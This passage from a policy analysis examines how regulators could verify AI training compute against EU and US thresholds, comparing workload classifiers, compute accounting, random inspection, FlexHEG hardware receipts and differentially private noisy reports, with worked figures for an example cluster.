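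The false-positive rate also depends on the workload. Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on undisguised work from familiar chips, but 97.6% on workloads absent from the classifier's training data. A cluster that runs a few services all year may therefore have a false-positive rate well above or below 3.06%.

### When errors come in groups

If each window independently had a 3.06% chance of a wrong label, random variation in the number of errors would hardly affect the annual total. The example cluster produces about 10^11 half-minute windows a year, and this variation would typically shift the total by less than 500 chip-hours, or 7 × 10^20 FLOP. The regulator could also remove nearly all the false positives by counting an hour as training only when most of its windows were labeled as training.

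In practice, a classifier that misjudges one window of a job is likely to misjudge the next one too. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest this, because lengthening the window from five seconds to two minutes raised accuracy from 98.15% to at most 99.0%. If the errors had been independent, combining 24 five-second windows should have removed almost all of them.

In an extreme case, the cluster's year would consist of 100 equally large jobs, and the classifier would get each job entirely right or entirely wrong. The classifier would mislabel about three jobs on average, but one or five would be unsurprising. Each job accounts for 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, so one mistake more or less than expected would shift the corrected total by more than the EU threshold.

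Kimpson found errors that were grouped in this way. He took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and ran them on recordings of prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads a user's question before it starts to answer. One wrongly labelled 2.4% of the windows as training, and the other wrongly labelled all of them. The second had also learned from examples of disguised training and caught hidden training that the first missed, so a regulator could not simply choose the classifier with fewer false positives.

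The table applies the correction to a year in which the example cluster trains nothing. The regulator assumes a false-positive rate of 3.06% in every row. In the last row, prompt processing takes up a tenth of the chip-hours and the classifier mislabels all of it.

| Actual false-positive rate | Chip-hours labelled as training | Corrected training total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.5 million | −1.4 × 10^25 |
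| 3.06% | 26.8 million | 0 |
| 4% | 35 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 100% on prompt processing, 3.06% on the rest | 112 million | 1.3 × 10^26 |

A negative total is obviously wrong, and it could also hide a real run. If the actual rate is 2%, the corrected total would stay below zero even if the cluster performed a run of 10^25 FLOP. The opposite error in the last row makes an honest operator appear to have trained past the US threshold.

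The regulator would do better to measure the error rates separately for each kind of work on the site's own chips. When Kimpson included prompt processing from the H200 in the data that a classifier learned from, the classifier mislabelled only 4% of the prompt-processing windows as training, although he tested it on the same recordings it had learned from. The measurements should also cover several days. A detector that he fitted to about four minutes of ordinary text generation flagged 11% of the rest of that run as unfamiliar, but 29% of the same kind of work on other days. To combine the separate rates, the regulator would also need the operator to declare how the cluster's time divides between the different kinds of work.

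An operator could exploit the calibration by secretly training during it. The classifier would correctly label this work as training, but the regulator would count those labels as false positives and subtract too much from every later report. Raising the measured false-positive rate by one percentage point would be enough to hide 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year on the example cluster. Kimpson demonstrated a similar weakness in his own detector, whose alarm threshold he had set using 340 windows of permitted work. Adding 18 windows of training raised the threshold so far that the detector completely missed one of the hidden training runs, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that the chips do only the declared work during calibration.

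## Accounting by chip time and by model

Compute accounting requires the operator to show that the chips were busy with something other than a forbidden run, whereas with a classifier the regulator has to look for such a run among the classifier's errors. As Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator keeps a register of every job and the regulator confirms as many entries as possible. The operator then argues that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

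The example cluster has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, and at 40% utilisation it performs 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. A run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would use 3.2% of the quarter's chip time, and a run at the US state threshold of 10^26 FLOP would use 32%. To rule out a run of either size, the regulator needs the unexplained share of chip time to be below the matching percentage. If the operator can account for 90% of the chip time, the other 10% is enough for 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator can rule out a run over the US state threshold but not one over the EU threshold.

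These limits assume that the whole run happened on this cluster in this quarter. If 3% of the chip time stays unexplained in each of two quarters, the two gaps together have room for 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could also combine a small gap here with chips that the regulator doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* allowing for this with a buffer, for example by halving each limit. That would leave the operator a margin of 1.6% for the EU threshold and 16% for the US one.

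### Checking the register

The regulator can check an entry by having part of the job rerun. The operator supplies the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model to a data centre that both sides trust. Staff there repeat a few segments and report only whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart consider the need for code access a major drawback and estimate that the method needs one to five years of development.

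An operator can also prove that some chips could not have taken part in a large training run, whatever they were doing. Large-scale training normally needs fast connections between thousands of chips, whereas generating text for users needs them only within a small group. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. One pod in the example cluster performs 4 × 10^23 FLOP a quarter and would need about six years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone. If the operator put 97,000 chips into pods, the other 3,000 could perform 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the quarter at 40% utilisation, just under the threshold.

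For the chips in pods, the regulator only needs inspections and cameras to confirm the wiring, without seeing code or estimating what the chips computed. The links might be too slow for some permitted work, such as serving images or video. Training methods that need little communication between sites would weaken the barrier.

### Turning operations into chip-hours

Re-running a job confirms how many operations it needed, but not how many chip-hours the operator spent on it. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, so the same job could take very different amounts of chip time. They set out three ways to compare declared work with what the chips did.

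| Method | What the regulator measures | How much the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours in use | Declared operations divided by peak speed and by the highest plausible utilisation |
| Hardware operations | Operations, estimated from power and other readings | Declared operations, plus an allowance for repeated calculations |
| Physical signature | Chip-hours in use | Chip-hours whose power or data traffic fits the declared job |

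A regulator that relies on an assumed utilisation has to guess high. Suppose it assumes 40% and the operator secretly achieves 50%. The operator can then finish a full quarter's declared work in 173 million chip-hours and use the other 43 million for a hidden run of 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 50% instead prevents this, but an honest operator running at 40% can then account for only 173 million of its 216 million chip-hours. The regulator has to treat the rest as possible room for a hidden run of the same size.

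In general, the amount that an honest operator cannot explain is

peak capacity × (assumed utilisation − actual utilisation).

The example cluster's peak capacity is 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP a quarter, so each percentage point of difference in utilisation leaves 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained. The regulator can be wrong by almost 13 points and still exclude a run of 10^26 FLOP, but by only 1.3 points for a run of 10^25. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, which at 40% utilisation is up to 0.8 of a point. They suggest that the regulator could help honest operators reach the assumed utilisation, perhaps with compensation.

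Counting hardware operations removes the need to guess utilisation, but the count includes repeated calculations. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they recalculated results to save memory. An operator who didn't recalculate could give the same explanation and use the extra operations for something else. If the regulator allows an extra third for recalculation on the example cluster, a quarter of the measured operations, or 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, could be hidden work. Allowing nothing extra would prevent this, but operators would have to stop recalculating, which would make training considerably less efficient. The allowance matters less for answering users, which normally involves no recalculation.

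The regulator would also have to estimate the operations. Even the best case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated from energy, 5.9% of peak capacity, comes to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the quarter, which is enough to exclude a run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^25.

A regulator can avoid both problems by using physical signatures to check whether each stretch of chip time resembles the declared job. Kimpson's detector does this for a single GPU. Fitted only to permitted work, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in which the chip was training, including training disguised in five different ways. But one version also falsely flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. If the regulator counted that share as unexplained, it could barely exclude a run of 10^26 in the quarter. Baker and colleagues also wonder whether an operator could complete a declared job in fewer chip-hours without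 changing its signature, which would free time for hidden work.

### Inspecting a random sample

Compute accounting needs an explanation for nearly every chip-hour. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes examining a few detailed records chosen at random instead. Suppose a run fills a share p of the chip-hours and an inspector picks k of them. The chance that every pick misses the run is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of touching it at least once is

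1 − (1 − p)^k.

A run of 10^25 FLOP uses a fraction p = 0.032 of the chip-hours in the example quarter, so sampling 93 chip-hours at random gives a 95% chance that at least one belongs to the run.

| Run (FLOP) | Share of the quarter | Chip-hours for a 95% chance | Chip-hours for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.32% | 935 | 1,437 |
| 10^25 | 3.2% | 93 | 142 |
| 10^26 | 32% | 8 | 12 |

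The sample is small because its size depends only on the share of chip time that the run fills. Finding a run that filled 3.2% of a cluster ten times larger would take the same 93 picks, although the run would also be ten times larger.

The calculation assumes that every chip-hour has a record and that the record would reveal the run. Shavit's design makes these assumptions more realistic but requires extra machinery. Each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) occasionally freezes the chip, copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory, and stores a hash of the copy, a short code that would differ if the weights were different. The timing has to be random, or the operator could swap in false weights just before each copy.

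Shavit's examples assume that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, so most chip-hours leave no record and the inspector reads a chip's whole log. If the example cluster trained a model on all its chips for three days, each chip would have a 26% chance of holding a copy from that run. An inspector who checked ten chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one copy.

A developer who uses few chips for a long time is harder to catch. Shavit calculated how many chips an inspector would need to check each year to have a 90% chance of catching a year-long run within 30 days of its end. The chips in this calculation have the same peak speed as those in the example cluster.

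| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The figures assume that the chips run at peak speed, which lets the developer use as few as possible. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about two and a half times as many chips, and about 300 inspections a year would be enough. Slowing the run further by using fewer chips would gain the developer little, because halving the number of chips halves the chance that any one inspection finds the run but doubles the number of inspection rounds it lasts through. Shavit found that this lowers the overall chance of detection by less than 5%, even for a run 100 times longer.

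If several companies each contribute a few chips to the same run, the inspectors have to sample all the companies' chips as one pool. For a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as the example cluster's, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year for runs of 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

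Finding a copy of some weights doesn't in itself prove that a forbidden run took place. Several other things have to be true:

- The regulator has a complete list of the chips, so that the operator can't keep some of them out of the sample.
- The operator hasn't disabled or altered the logging. Inspectors would check serial numbers and look for physical tampering, either on site or at a neutral location.
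- The operator has kept the training data, settings and intermediate weights, and a trusted data centre can re-run part of the training to confirm that they lead to the copied weights.
- Nobody can construct a false training history that leads to the same weights. Shavit thinks this is plausible but leaves it as an open problem.
- The copy comes from late enough in the run.

The last condition matters because a model that has used only 4 × 10^24 FLOP is still legal, and the developer could say that training stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. The regulator could instead search for runs above half the threshold, but then only the second half of a 10^25 run would count as evidence in the example quarter. That half takes up 1.6% of the chip time, so the inspector would need 186 chip-hours instead of 93.

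Another gap is that AI chips also run climate models and other programs that leave no model weights to copy. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell such work from training, so the regulator would have to exempt some chips from logging until someone finds one. Exempting 5% of the example cluster would allow 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of unlogged computation a quarter.

Random inspection protects developers differently from an aggregate report. Most of their records stay private, and the few that inspectors choose go to a sealed data centre, which reports only a pass or a fail. But the operator has to keep a detailed history of every training run in case an inspector asks for it.

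### A total that travels with the model

The law refers to the cumulative compute of one model, which neither chip-hour accounting nor random inspection measures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would measure it. The design, called FlexHEG, seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction.

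When the chip sends out an intermediate result, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt for the operations that produced it. The result might be part of the model's weights or a gradient, which is a correction to the weights calculated from a batch of data. The guarantee processor on the receiving chip adds that chip's own operations and passes the updated receipt on. The finished model therefore comes with a record of all the computation that contributed to it.

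A running total on each receipt would count some work twice, because chips send results back and forth throughout training. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

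The proposed solution is to list each chip separately. Every chip gets a new ID when it starts up, and each receipt includes a log of these IDs and how many operations each chip has performed. When a guarantee processor receives a log, it adds any chips it hasn't seen before to its own list. For chips already on the list, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

| Step | Entry for chip A | Entry for chip B | Total |
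|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B | 2,000 | – | 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations and sends the result back | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A performs another 500 and sends the result to B | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 |

In the last step, B replaces its old entry for A (2,000) with 2,500 instead of adding the two. The logs stay small enough to send with every result. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, so the example cluster's would take up about 3 megabytes. Chips in a large training run typically send each other gigabytes of data.

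This solves the attribution problem because the total is tracked for each model, wherever it was trained. Suppose one company half-trains a model on the example cluster and a second company finishes it in the next quarter, each using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The exported weights come with a signed certificate containing the full log, and the second company's chips add their compute to that log, so the finished model has a total of 10^26 FLOP. The regulator doesn't need a permanent customer code or a list of the developer's cloud accounts.

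Operators could still try to hide computation in the data they feed into the chips. For example, they might label half-trained weights from an unmonitored cluster as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect samples of the data and vouch for its origin, or that the system could reject any data that hadn't existed for a certain time. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay before a developer could reuse the result, reaching 10^27 FLOP in secret would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. The system would admit small amounts of unexplained data immediately but record how much had entered.

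The receipts also cover a slightly different set of operations from the EU rule. They include every operation that could have influenced the model, even the repeated calculations that the rule leaves out. But they can miss operations used to generate discarded synthetic data, which the rule counts, because a chip that produced only discarded samples would never send anything to the training run. The regulator would need to adjust the total or change the rule to match what the hardware can count.

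### What the receipts disclose, and when they could exist

A regulator doesn't need to see the logs. Petrie and colleagues describe how the guarantee processors could add up the receipts and release only a signed statement that a model used less than a given number of FLOP. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the regulator might learn only that the total was below 10^25. A competitor who obtained the statement would not learn the number of chips, their utilisation or the dates of the run.

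Total privacy is less likely. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, because nobody could be sure that the enclosures and software had no flaws. Inspectors would need a register of who owned each device and where it was. The regulator would also have to know about chips without the hardware, because they would produce no receipts.

FlexHEG remains a proposal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a chipmaker built the hardware into its designs, the new chips would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. Ansari cites a similar estimate for tamper-proof counting of operations, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. Adding the hardware to existing chips could be faster, and Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for it, but an attacker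 can disconnect a separate part more easily.

As of December 2026, chipmakers are introducing much simpler checks. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia is requiring cloud companies outside the United States to run software that verifies where its chips are, and plans on-site inspections. Knowing a chip's location would help a regulator keep its list of chips complete, but would not show what the chip has computed. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) observes that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads are not yet ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down.

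### Are totals enough between rival states?

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that high-level figures, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of compute spent on training, are insufficient for agreements between rival states. His examples of possible agreements between the United States and China include approving AI systems before deployment, keeping their written reasoning readable, and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns. A developer could break any of these rules with a model trained on 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and even a perfect compute total would not reveal it.

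Cankaya also assumes a much more powerful opponent than most domestic regulators face. In his worst case, a government and all its companies work together to deceive another state, so that state can't trust any cloud provider or auditor in the country. He therefore wants devices on the network cables to capture evidence of every piece of AI work. The other state would receive only hashes at first, and would later choose random records to check in a sealed environment. This resembles Shavit's sampling, but with far denser records.

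The objection is convincing for rules about how states use AI. It is weaker for an agreement that only limits training compute, because a trustworthy total for each model is then what the other side needs. Petrie and colleagues propose such limits between states as one use of FlexHEG. Cankaya presents his system as a working draft and asks readers whether capturing every workload is "trying too much".

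More detailed records would not help find chips that a state has hidden altogether. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, as evidence that no undeclared work ran there. It leaves detecting undeclared clusters to other methods.

Within one country, the case for totals is stronger. The California, New York and EU thresholds are totals, and regulators can require companies to keep records and penalise those that falsify them. Petrie and Aarne accept that cloud providers could act as trusted intermediaries for domestic rules, whereas rival states may have no intermediary that both trust. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how auditors could calculate each customer's total from existing billing records, usage figures and logs of which chips the provider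 assigned to whom. Because such audits are fairly intrusive, the regulator could limit them to customers who exceed a set number of GPU-hours in a quarter. The calculation is essentially the EU's hardware formula applied to a customer, so it still depends on the assumed utilisation and doesn't separate one model's compute from another's.

Developers who own their data centres are the hardest domestic case, because no outside provider keeps the records. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer that claims to use 80% of its compute for answering users and 20% for training, but devotes the whole facility to training a single model. On the example cluster, it would report 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training for the quarter, well below the US threshold, when the true figure was 3.1 × 10^26. A domestic regulator could require the developer to keep the job register that compute accounting needs, and fine it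 if entries sampled at random were false.

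## Adding noise to one total: when a threshold can still be checked

Publishing only a cluster's total compute can still reveal confidential work. Suppose a competitor knows that the example cluster uses about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP a month to answer users. If the operator publishes a total of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP for June, the competitor can infer by subtraction that the cluster did an extra 10^25 FLOP, probably to train something new. Adding noise to the total makes this inference unreliable. It can also make it harder for a regulator to check the total against a legal threshold, to a degree that depends mainly on what the operator wants to hide.

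A literature search found no proposal to add differentially private noise to AI compute reports. Heim and Koessler want protocols that let outside parties verify training compute while keeping proprietary information confidential, and Heim and colleagues would protect that information by withholding it. The results below therefore come from applying standard theorems to the example cluster. They assume that the operator starts with an accurate total, adds the noise honestly, and publishes only one report.

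### What differential privacy guarantees

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. According to *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (Digalakis, 2023), earlier ways of protecting published data had failed against a series of attacks. One of these attacks is differencing, which the competitor uses on the June total.

The definition compares two datasets that differ in one protected unit. In a census, the unit is usually one person's record. In a compute report, it could be one chip-hour, one job or one whole training run. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, including the random step. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair of datasets A and B and every set S of possible results,

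Pr[M(A) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(B) is in S]

Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. The rule also applies with A and B swapped, so it limits the ratio in both directions. At ε = 0.1, changing the protected unit can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which gives hardly any protection.

Suppose the competitor thinks there is an even chance that a particular job ran in June. If the report protects that job at ε = 1, reading the report can raise the odds to at most 2.72 to 1, or a probability of 73%. No further calculation on the published figure can raise them above this limit. Digalakis notes that how to choose ε in practice is an open question.

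Two datasets can differ in whether they include a unit or in what that unit contains. The US Census Bureau had to use the second kind of difference for the 2020 census, according to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022). The Bureau had already published the exact population, so it could no longer hide the number of records. Similarly, anyone can work out that a registered cluster of 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so noise can hide only what the chips did in that time.

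### How much noise a total needs

The standard method for a total is the Laplace mechanism. The operator adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale, b, is

b = D / ε

where D is the most that one protected unit can change the total. On average, the noise moves the total up or down by b. The chance that it raises the total by more than some amount t is ½ × e^(−t/b), and the chance that it lowers the total by more than t is the same.

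This satisfies the definition because of the exponential shape. Each time the distance between a published figure and the true total grows by b, the figure becomes less likely by a factor of e. If two datasets' totals differ by at most D, any published figure is at most D closer to one total than to the other, so its probabilities under the two datasets differ by a factor of at most e^(D/b), which is e^ε.

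A chip-hour on the example cluster normally corresponds to 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, but the guarantee must hold even if the chip runs at peak speed, so D is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

Jobs are harder because they have no natural maximum size. Other uses of differential privacy often cap what each unit can contribute to the total. In a compute report, however, a cap of 10^24 FLOP per job would make a run of 10^25 look like a run of 10^24, hiding the runs the regulator was looking for. The operator could instead leave the total uncapped and promise full protection only to jobs of up to 10^24. Larger jobs would still get some protection. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) gives the general rule that a group of k protected units gets a guarantee of k × ε. A job of 3 × 10^24 would count as three units, so its ε would be 3 instead of 1.

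Overlapping figures also need more noise. If a report gives the cluster's total, the part spent on training and the part spent on the largest model, one job can change all three, and D triples. *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* (Pujol, McKenna and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem in census counts of three groups, each contained in the one before. It adds noise to the non-overlapping parts and sums them to get the larger groups, so one person can change only one of the counts that receive noise. An operator could similarly publish separate figures for the largest model, other training and everything else.

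### Deriving the undecidable band

A regulator who receives a noisy total has to decide which reported figure will trigger an inquiry. Suppose the threshold is the EU's 10^25 FLOP, and the noise has b = 10^24, which protects any job of up to 10^24 FLOP at ε = 1. Suppose also that the regulator is willing to miss 5% of the models whose true total is exactly at the threshold. Noise has a 5% chance of lowering a total by more than b × ln 10, or about 2.3 × b, so the trigger has to be 2.3 × 10^24 below the threshold, at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

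If the regulator also wants to limit false alarms to 5%, it can promise this only to models whose true total is a further 2.3 × b below the trigger, at 5.4 × 10^24 or less. Between 5.4 × 10^24 and 10^25 lies the undecidable band. Its width is

2 × ln 10 × D/ε ≈ 4.6 × D/ε

| True total (FLOP) | Chance that the reported total reaches the trigger |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 0.5% |
| 5.4 × 10^24 | 5% |
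| 7 × 10^24 | 25% |
| 9 × 10^24 | 86% |
| 10^25 | 95% |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 99.3% |

The 5% error rate is a convention. With 1% errors on each side, the band widens to 7.8 × D/ε, and with 10% errors it shrinks to 3.2 × D/ε. The regulator could avoid most false alarms by setting the trigger at the threshold, but it would then miss half of the models that only just reach 10^25.

Noise also weakens the upper limits that make the totals of small clusters useful. With the noise above, the regulator could rule out a run over the EU threshold only if the reported total were below 7.7 × 10^24. If a cluster's true total were 8 × 10^24, an exact report would rule out such a run, but a noisy report would fall below 7.7 × 10^24 only 37% of the time.

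A total above the trigger is a good reason to ask for the exact records, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that penalties under California's SB 53 can reach $1 million.

### Four choices of protected unit

The table gives the width of the band for four protected units, all at ε = 1 and with 5% errors on each side.

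| Protected unit | D (FLOP) | Width of the band (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip-hour at peak speed | 3.6 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |
| One job of 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 46% | 4.6% |
| The whole cluster for a day at peak speed | 8.6 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4 times | 40% |
| One run of 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 4.6 times | 46% |

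Adding enough noise to protect one chip-hour barely affects the regulator's check, because the example cluster crosses a band of 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP in less than half a second. It also gives the developer almost no useful protection, because what one chip did in one hour has no commercial value. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. By the rule for groups, its ε is 6.9 million, so the noise does not hide the run at all. An operator could truthfully describe such a report as differentially private at ε = 1, even though a competitor could still carry out the June subtraction almost perfectly.

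A job of 10^24 FLOP is more worth hiding. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computation for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, so a job a tenth of that size would cost around $700,000. Noise on this scale would hide a fair-sized experiment or a small model. The US threshold would still be easy to check, since the band covers only totals from 9.5 × 10^25 to 10^26, but the band covers almost half of the range below the EU threshold.

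An operator might want to hide what the whole cluster did on any one day, for example to keep the end date of a training run private. The band is then four times as large as the EU threshold. To catch 95% of models at the threshold, the regulator would have to set its trigger below zero, at −9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and would then flag 84% of clusters that had done nothing. The band is this wide partly because D assumes the cluster runs at peak speed. If the operator could prove that the cluster never exceeds 40% utilisation, D would fall to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the band would still be 1.6 times the threshold.

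Noise that hides a whole run of 10^25 FLOP makes the EU check useless, because the regulator would have to flag 86% of idle clusters. The US check still works roughly, but it is unreliable for totals between 5.4 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A regulator with a threshold of 10^26 can therefore let developers hide much larger jobs than one with a threshold of 10^25. To keep this unreliable band no wider than a tenth of the threshold at ε = 1, the noise can hide a job of at most about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the EU and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the US states.

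By coincidence, noise that protects a job of 10^24 FLOP produces the same band as the EU's existing 30% margin, from 5.4 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. An EU regulator that already accepts the margin would have little reason to object that a band this wide makes a report worthless. Noise also has an advantage, because the provider can influence the utilisation it assumes but not the noise. If the true total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, honestly drawn noise has only a 34% chance of putting the report below 10^25.

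If a report contains both sources of error, they add up. A provider might underestimate by the full margin and then draw noise that lowers the figure further, so the trigger has to fall to 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Another might overestimate and draw noise that raises its figure, so the band runs from 2.2 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, 78% of the range below the threshold.

### A limit for every kind of noise

The definition of differential privacy implies that no noise, whether Laplace or better designed, can hide a training run from competitors and still let the regulator detect it.

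Let the protected unit be a whole run. Let A be the operator's records with the run and B the same records without it, and let S be the set of reports that would make the regulator raise an alarm. The probability of an alarm with the run is the detection rate, and the probability of an alarm without it is the false-alarm rate. Putting them into the definition gives

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate.

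At ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the regulator can detect at most 2.72 × 5% = 13.6% of runs. If it ignored the report and raised alarms at random in 5% of cases, it would detect 5% of them.

The statisticians Wasserman and Zhou proved a two-sided version, which *The Symmetric alpha-Stable Privacy Mechanism* (2023) sets out. If p is the false-alarm rate and q is the share of runs that the regulator misses, both of the following must hold:

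p + e^ε × q ≥ 1

e^ε × p + q ≥ 1

Setting p and q to 5% gives e^ε ≥ 19, so ε must be at least 2.94. The table shows the highest detection rate possible under any mechanism at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 2.94 | 95% |
| 4 | 98.3% |

Randomised response, a very simple mechanism, reaches 95% detection at ε = 2.94. The operator reports only whether a run took place, and gives the wrong answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε). That probability is 5% at ε = 2.94 and 27% at ε = 1.

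With Laplace noise, the regulator needs an ε of 4.6 to detect a run this reliably, so a different kind of noise could help, but not by much. The rule for groups extends the limit to smaller protected units. If two datasets differ by k jobs, the regulator can tell them apart with 5% errors only if k × ε is at least 2.94. At ε = 1, no mechanism can reliably separate totals two full-sized jobs apart, and Laplace noise needs a gap of 4.6 jobs. Pujol and colleagues give nearly the same limit for census counts. By their formula, no differentially private method can distinguish counts about 3/ε people apart at a 5% error rate.

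Practitioners often use a slightly looser definition, which adds a small probability δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. This raises the highest possible detection rate by δ, so a δ of one in a million leaves the 13.6% limit practically unchanged.

The limit is so strict because the competitor and the regulator both want to know whether the run happened, and noise affects every reader of a report equally. At ε = 2.94 the regulator can be right 95% of the time, but so can the competitor. At ε = 1 neither can learn much. With Laplace noise, even a reported total as high as 10^27 FLOP would be only 2.72 times as likely with the run as without it.

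The operator can avoid the dilemma by giving the regulator the exact total in confidence and the public the noisy one. It would then rely on the regulator to keep the exact total secret, as providers do under the EU's confidentiality rules. The United States has long made a similar exception for its census. Pujol and colleagues point out that officials use unprotected population counts to divide the seats in Congress among the states, because accuracy matters so much there.

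### Census counts near a legal cut-off

Nobody has tested noisy compute reports, but researchers have studied how noise affects legal cut-offs that depend on population counts. Section 203 of the US Voting Rights Act requires some counties and towns to provide ballots and other election material in a minority language. A place qualifies for a language if more than 5% of its voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, speak the language and have limited English. That group's illiteracy rate must also exceed the national average. In 2016 the Census Bureau found that 263 of about 8,000 places qualified. These places had 21.7 million voting-age citizens.

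Pujol and colleagues treated the published 2016 counts for Spanish speakers in 5,180 counties and towns as the true counts. Under the legal rule, 175 of these places qualified. The researchers added Laplace noise 1,000 times at each of four values of ε, applied the rule to the noisy counts, and recorded how often each of the 175 places still qualified.

| ε | Qualifying places with over 95% correct results | Lowest rate of correct results for any qualifying place |
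|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Over 95% |
| 1 | 92% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 37% |

At ε = 0.1, the noise changes each count by only ten people on average. Maricopa County in Arizona, which has over four million inhabitants, qualified every time, while Knox County in Texas, with fewer than 4,000, qualified only 63% of the time. Both received the same amount of noise, but Knox County was closer to the cut-off. Distance from the cut-off also explains why the results differ for models at 3 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP in the calculation above. Noise also made some places qualify when they should not have, and the worst-affected of these got the right result only 54% of the time.

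Pujol and colleagues also tried a more sophisticated method called DAWA, which combines similar places before adding noise. At ε = 0.01, its counts were on average 30% more accurate than with Laplace noise. But it did worse at the cut-off, and at ε = 0.1 some qualifying places failed in every trial because DAWA had grouped them with places that did not qualify. A regulator choosing between noise methods should therefore test them near the legal threshold and give little weight to their average error.

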